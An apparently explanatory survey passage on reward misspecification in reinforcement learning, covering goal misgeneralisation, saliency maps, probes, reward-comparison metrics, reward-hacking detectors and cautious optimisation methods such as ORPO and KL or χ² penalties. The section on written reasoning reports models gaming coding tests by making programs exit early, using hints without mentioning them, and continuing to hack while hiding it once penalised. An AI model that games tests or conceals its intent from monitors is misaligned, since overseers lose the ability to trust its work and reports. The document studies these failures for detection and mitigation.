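Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when standard training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training mazes in which heading for the corner is a mistake, and suppose training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, some policy that always heads for the corner meets this stopping condition.

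A mistake in one maze lowers the return by at most 1, so mistakes in a share α of the mazes lower the average return by at most α. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes and training stops within 0.02 of the best return. A mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, and missing it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the average loss is more than 0.45. Under the theorem, such a policy exists, but training may not find it.

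Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied training that searches for the mazes where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) is largest. They proved that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent loses at most ε on any mixture of those mazes. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than standard training, but did not always prevent it.

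Such a search could also help with diagnosis, because it finds situations where the agent's goal and the reward differ. But it works only if the reward is correct in those situations, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. If the mouse were rewarded for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there and ignored the cheese would have no regret, so the search would not reveal the faulty reward.

Which goal an agent learns also depends on features that are not part of the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a larger study of maze agents, in which shape generally mattered more than colour. Each of its 108 main agents learned to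 reach one coloured shape, or two in sequence, and was then tested on 276 pairs of objects.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that finish training on the same reward can therefore pursue different things in a new maze, so a designer who looks only at the last reward function may misjudge both.

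### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the policy changed:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and π gives the network's raw score for each action. If blurring the ball changes the scores for two actions from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1, the patch has a saliency of 0.5. Repeating this across the screen produces the map.

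Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents with a known fault. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play, but the saliency maps showed that the agents given hints were relying on them.

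They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. From ordinary videos, 35.5% picked the control agent and 48.4% picked the one using the hints. Adding saliency maps raised the control agent's share to 58.1% and lowered the other's to 25.8%, but about four students in ten still picked the wrong agent or couldn't tell. This was also an easy case, because the researchers had planted the fault in a part of the screen that has nothing to do with the game.

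In one case, saliency maps led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to be tracking the corridors they had cleared of dots, but not the ghosts they needed to avoid. The researchers found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of 0 rather than a penalty. The reward may not have been wrong, though, because a player who avoids ghosts survives to collect more dots and so earns more reward. Greydanus and colleagues say the reward seems too sparse for their agent to learn this, so the case is partly a failure of learning.

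People can also read more into a saliency map than it supports. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible explanations by altering the games themselves:

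- In Breakout, a gap in the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the wall. If so, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right.
- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the kind of change. But the saliency maps looked much the same in every case.
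- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached. Measurements showed no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. Their tests covered one learning algorithm and two games, so we can't tell from them how often such explanations fail. Still, in Amidar the agent's performance changed while the maps barely changed, which is a serious problem for diagnosis.

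### Testing explanations by changing the network

Researchers can also test an explanation by altering the network's internal activity and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Ulisse Mini and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a maze agent of the kind that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels. They also found that the network pursued different targets depending on the situation, so a diagnosis that named only the cheese or only the corner would have been incomplete.

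In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The agent's network has a memory that it updates several times before each move. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity how the agent would later cross each square and push each box. The probes could identify a route before the agent took it.

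A successful probe does not prove that the agent uses the information. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity to represent a different route, and the agent's moves changed to match. In another 2025 study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some channels represent moves in particular directions, and other parts of the network extend these moves into longer paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

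These findings qualify the earlier account of model-free learning. Unlike a table of Q-values, a deep network can learn to represent the effects of its actions without being trained to predict the environment.

This kind of evidence is stronger than a saliency map for diagnosing rewards, but narrower than a designer needs. A probe can detect only concepts that someone thought to look for. With a probe, a designer might learn in advance that a vacuum robot is planning to tip out its bin, but not whether the reward favoured tipping or the robot learned the habit for some other reason.

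### Checking the reward without reading the policy

A reward function is often easier to examine than a policy. It may be a few lines of code, and even a reward model outputs only a number that anyone can compare with a number from elsewhere. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). The method starts by putting each reward into a standard form:

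C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. This step cancels any potential-based shaping. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps, the distance between them is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor or an added constant, and 1 for exact opposites. Calculating it doesn't require training an agent.

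EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can give weight to transitions that could never happen. For example, we can write the vacuum robot's true reward as minus the number of dirty patches in the next state, or as minus the number that the chosen action normally leaves. In the real room, the two are always equal. But if EPIC draws states and actions uniformly and independently, 90 of the 108 combinations are impossible, such as waiting on a clean floor and finding five dirty patches. The two versions differ on many of these, and the EPIC distance between them is 0.50. The distance from the proxy to the true reward is 0.76 or 0.56, depending on which version of the true reward we use. In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed a related measure that accounts for which transitions are likely.

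EPIC also needs both reward functions, so it can't compare a proxy with a true reward that nobody has written down. It can compare a learned reward with a known one in an experiment, or two drafts of a reward with each other. A small EPIC distance doesn't rule out a rare, large error, for the same reason that a reward model's low average error doesn't.

The trajectory alignment coefficient compares a reward function with a person's judgement instead of a written true reward. Calarina Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the coefficient measures how well that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same examples by their returns under the reward function. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

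For the vacuum robot, a person would rank vacuuming and then waiting first, the bin-tipping cycle second and waiting forever last. The proxy swaps the first two, so the rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, and the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The designer would see the problem before she trained anything. But if none of the examples showed a robot tipping out its bin, the coefficient could be a perfect 1.

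In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked reward functions that produced good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient. They also reported less mental effort with it, and 82% preferred having it. The sample is small, and the participants chose between existing reward functions, so the study does not show how well the coefficient would help someone find an unknown fault in a new reward.

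Learned reward models are networks too, so they also need inspection. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell examined learned rewards using saliency maps and altered inputs, and found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. Some of the highlighted features changed the reward's output but not which behaviour it favoured, so methods designed for policies may not suit rewards.

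With language models, researchers can test a reward model on far more inputs than any person would read. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Brian Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. The scores differed considerably between models and depended on how the prompt was worded. This kind of test can expose some faults without training a policy, but one-token answers reveal little about how a reward model scores a long argument or a program.

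### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

A designer who can't interpret a policy can still compare its behaviour with that of a policy she trusts. Pan and colleagues based a test on this comparison, aimed at detecting the harmful policies from their traffic and COVID experiments. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward. A detector ran the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between its action probabilities and those of the trusted policy in the same situation. The suspicion score was either the mean or the range of these distances.

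The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and type of error | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
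|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer who didn't know what kind of fault to expect couldn't rely on any of them. Detection also depends heavily on how the distances are combined. Suppose a COVID policy acts like the trusted one on 195 days out of 200 and differs from it by a distance of 0.8 on the other five. The mean distance is only 0.02, but the range is 0.8. The range may have worked so much better on that task because the differences were concentrated on a few days.

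False alarms were a problem even where the AUROC was high. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F-1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms, at the threshold that maximises it. Choosing that threshold required knowing which policies were problematic. The best score on the COVID task was 0.923, which corresponds to catching all six problematic policies and wrongly flagging one of the seven acceptable ones. The best score on the bottleneck task was 0.900, which corresponds to catching all nine problematic policies and wrongly flagging two of the three acceptable ones.

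These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not whether the difference is harmful. A policy that has learned to drive better than the trusted one also differs from it, and improvement is the reason for training a new policy.

Later detectors check for several signs of reward hacking at once. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six signs, including sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions and a weakening correlation between proxy and true reward. They tested their detector on games, simulated robots and grid worlds, with five algorithms, including deep Q-learning. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% involved hacking. The detector caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

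If the test episodes contained the same share of hacking, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 6% of normal episodes. At that rate, most alarms would be false when hacking is rare. If one episode in 100 involved hacking, the detector would raise about 685 alarms in 10,000 episodes, and only about 82 would be correct.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined true objective. Their most important detector compares the proxy reward with the true one, so a designer who has only the proxy could not use it. The exact scores are also uncertain, because the paper gives the combined detector's AUROC as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

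### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers evidence that an Atari agent can't provide. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more capable model during training on coding tasks. In one test, GPT-4o caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, compared with 60% from the actions alone. In some cases, the model had written a plan to make the program exit before the tests could fail.

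A model's written reasoning can help distinguish the possible causes of a failure. When a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the code alone may not show whether the model exploited the tests or tried to solve the problem and made a mistake. A plan in the reasoning to store the expected answers would suggest an exploit, while a flawed attempt at the general problem would suggest a lack of skill. Developers can then repair the test named in the plan without having to interpret the network's weights.

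A model's written reasoning does not record everything that caused its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in six artificial environments where a hint in the prompt revealed a wrong answer that the reward favoured. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A stated plan to hack is therefore much better evidence than the absence of one. Written reasoning can also become less reliable during training, especially if developers penalise models for writing about hacks. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained this way kept hacking but stopped mentioning it.

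## What limits the damage when the reward cannot be made right?

A designer can stop training early, collect fresh labels or repair test environments. Another option is to accept that the reward is imperfect and change how the agent optimises it, so that the agent aims for something more cautious than the highest proxy return. This reduces performance somewhat, and it helps only if the designer can trust something other than the reward.

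### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and not as a definition that holds everywhere. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. In symbols,

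P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ and w\* are the weights in the written and true rewards, and φ(ξ) counts how often a trajectory ξ meets each feature, such as a type of terrain. E averages over the trajectories that an agent trained on w̃ would follow in the training environment. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for each possible true reward.

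In their main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. Suppose her training map offers a route with six steps of dirt and a shortcut with four steps of grass. The true penalty per step is 1 for dirt and either 3 or 1 for grass. If Alice writes a grass penalty of 3, the robot takes the dirt route, and if she writes 1, it takes the shortcut.

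With β = 1, she would write a penalty of 3 for grass with probability 0.998 if the true penalty is 3, and 0.12 if it is 1. If both penalties were equally likely beforehand, a 3 in her reward raises the probability that the true penalty is 3 from 0.5 to 0.89. Neither route contains lava, so her choice doesn't change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

The robot then enters a new map, where it can reach the target over three steps of lava or ten steps of dirt. Alice's reward gives 0 for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives through. Suppose the true value of lava could equally well be −5, 0 or 5 per step. Averaging these values gives 0 again and leads to the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

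ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

where w ranges over a sample of plausible true rewards. The worst case is −15 for the lava and −10 for the dirt, so the robot takes the dirt route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of each test map. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. It still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

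The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even things its designer would welcome, such as a pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each environment, which a model-free agent can't do. The 2017 version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) loosens this restriction, requiring only that approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards is feasible. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes caution as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible true rewards.

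The method fails if the written reward is already wrong in the training environment. For example, the vacuum robot's written reward leads it to tip out its bin even in the room the designer had in mind. A robot that assumed the reward worked well there would infer that she wanted the dirt tipped out.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach starts from a base policy that already does the task acceptably and penalises the agent for departing from it. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward "r-correlated" with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

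They proved a lower limit on how much a new policy π improves on the base policy π₀:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

J is the average reward over a policy's visits, which for the vacuum robot is a tenth of its return. σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the visits have shifted. If f(s, a) is the share of π's visits that go to action a in state s, and f₀(s, a) is the base policy's share, then

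χ² = Σ f(s, a)² / f₀(s, a) − 1

Since the designer can't compute the left side of the inequality, the agent maximises the part of the right side that depends on its policy:

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

Suppose the base policy is the earlier vacuum robot's policy, which tips out the bin on 1% of the steps when the floor is clean. We can write the true reward as 10 for each patch removed and −50 for tipping out the bin. This differs from the earlier version only by potential-based shaping. The correlation r is then 0.81. In the table, we multiply the objective by 10 to match the earlier returns.

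| Policy | Proxy return | Penalty | Objective | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 4.31 | 0 | 4.31 | −9.80 |
| Never tips out its bin | 4.10 | 0.26 | 3.84 | −9.05 |
| Always tips out its bin when the floor is clean | 8.74 | 5.47 | 3.27 | −25.6 |

The penalty removes the robot's incentive to tip out the bin constantly, but it also keeps the robot from stopping altogether, even though stopping would be better than the base policy.

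Whether a proxy meets the definition depends on how the true reward is written. If the true reward is minus the number of dirty patches, as before, its correlation with the proxy is −0.73, because the robot earns proxy reward while the floor is still dirty. The proxy would then fail the definition, even though both versions of the true reward rank every policy in the same order.

### Why visit counts matter more than action probabilities

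The usual KL penalty for language models compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail over many steps. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Visit counts reflect this change because they record which glucose levels the patient reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee like theirs.

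One reason to prefer χ² divergence to KL divergence is that it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If a policy takes a step 100 times as often as the base policy, KL gives that step a weight of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, while χ² gives it a weight of about 100.

Visit counts are difficult to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), trains a second network to tell the new policy's steps from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the ratio of the visit counts, and PPO trains the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on that ratio.

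They tested ORPO in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, on a language model, and in a small garden where a robot waters tomatoes. The garden's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was the true reward. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength.

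| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

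When a language model gives a single answer, penalising visit counts is equivalent to penalising action probabilities, so the only comparison left is between χ² and KL penalties.

Caution limited improvement more in some environments than in others. The χ² penalty on visit counts achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11% in the COVID environment. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

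### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can fail even for a language model that gives one answer at a time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The expected value of the KL-penalised objective given earlier is then E[U(π)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The outcome provably depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to 0.

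Suppose the proxy reward's error on the base model's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy copies the base model, except that one time in 100 it gives an answer with an error above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15. A second policy that gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

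If the true reward is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, such policies are on average no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is a lack of improvement rather than a disaster. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and they think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely produce a different kind of policy. They consider failure likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a target value, as some do.

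If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, and the results were consistent with light tails. They also searched for answers with extreme scores. The highest-scoring answer they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

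Overoptimisation occurs in practice, so if these models are typical, heavy tails are not its main cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on an answer's quality. For example, if a proxy makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones, the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre.

They point out that applying KL to visit counts does not remove the weakness. A χ² penalty is harder to get around, because a policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the base policy. In the example with errors above 1,000, χ² is about 100,000. The bound gives no protection if the error's tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

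Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but may misspecify the reward in another way. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has the objective

max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

where R ranges over the rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. The inner minimum has an exact solution. If J̃ is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the agent maximises

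r J̃ − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − J̃²)

Unlike ORPO's penalty, this penalty subtracts J̃² from χ², so it is smaller when the change in visits is towards steps that the proxy favours. For the vacuum robot that always tips out its bin, the formula gives −0.25, which means that in the worst case its average true reward is 0.25 standard deviations below the base policy's. In this small example, the actual true reward is the worst case.

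Liu and colleagues used the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues but did their own runs, so the true rewards below differ from those in the previous table.

| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

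Worst-case training beat the base policy in all five environments but did worse than ORPO in three. This is expected, because it prepares for true rewards that turn out not to apply. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did better in the traffic and COVID environments, scoring −675 and −9.9. It also shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. However, its worst-case results declined when the true reward included features missing from training.

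The trained policies improved on the true rewards in the tests, but the theorem did not guarantee these gains. The base policy scores 0 on the worst-case objective, since it has no proxy gain and no change in visits. Liu and colleagues report worst-case scores for the trained policies at nine values of r in each of four environments. All 36 are below 0, so by that measure keeping the base policy would have been safer.

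### Discounting uncertain rewards

A designer with no trusted policy might instead tell the agent to rely less on rewards that seem uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that the reward can be far wrong only where uncertainty is high. The method trains several Q-functions and collects reward estimates from several annotators. It then chooses actions by the score

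μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average Q-value, σ_m measures how much the Q-functions disagree, and σ_h measures how much the annotators disagree. The weights λ, α and β control the strength of the discount. If an action has an average Q-value of 12 and a weighted uncertainty of 1, its score is 6, so the agent prefers an action with an average Q-value of 10 and no uncertainty.

The formula works as intended only for positive values. An action worth −10 with the same uncertainty scores −5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. This would be a problem for rewards that are always negative, such as minus the number of dirty patches.

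The tests are small. The main ones use grids of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 squares, with a goal worth 10 and one to three trap squares worth 4. Three simulated annotators supply the reward estimates. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 93.6% less than the count of about 4,290 for deep Q-learning. Another table in the paper gives 10 and 141 visits for the same grid size.

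The agent's average reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for deep Q-learning. Singha attributes the gap to the agent avoiding the traps, which explains much of it. But the goal alone was worth 10, so an average of 1.23 gives little reason to think the agent usually reached it. The paper also includes tests on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d.

An agent can also be certain and wrong. After enough training, all the vacuum robot's Q-functions would give tipping out the bin the same value, 7.87. Annotators who reported the sensor's readings would also agree. The discount would then be close to zero for the behaviour where it matters most.

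### When the trusted part is wrong too

All these methods move the problem from the reward to something else that has to be right. With ORPO and worst-case training, this includes the base policy. Suppose the base policy already tips out the robot's bin whenever the floor is clean. The robot only ever vacuums or tips, and vacuuming scores higher than tipping on both rewards. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is therefore 1, and neither method gives any sign that the base policy is bad.

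The value of r also matters. Liu and colleagues report the true reward for their worst-case method at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Environment | Values of r that beat the base policy | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| COVID | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Glucose | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only 13 of the 36 settings beat the base policy. With r = 0.1, the tomato robot scored 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. In theory, a low r should only make the agent more cautious, so the failure probably lies in the training or in the estimated visit counts. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best estimated worst case, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and all their choices beat the base policy.

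The correlation also doesn't cover steps that the base policy never takes. The guarantees exclude policies that take such steps, so the agent has to recognise and avoid them. In the COVID and glucose environments, the network that compares visits found no such steps, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may miss rare ones.

They suggest estimating r by having someone judge the true reward for a sample of the base policy's steps. If 100 independent steps gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. But a small sample can miss rare but important steps. The vacuum robot that tips out its bin on 1% of clean-floor steps does so on about 0.6% of all its steps, so a sample of 100 would contain no tipping about 56% of the time. In those samples, the estimated correlation would be 1 if the true reward is written as 10 per patch removed.
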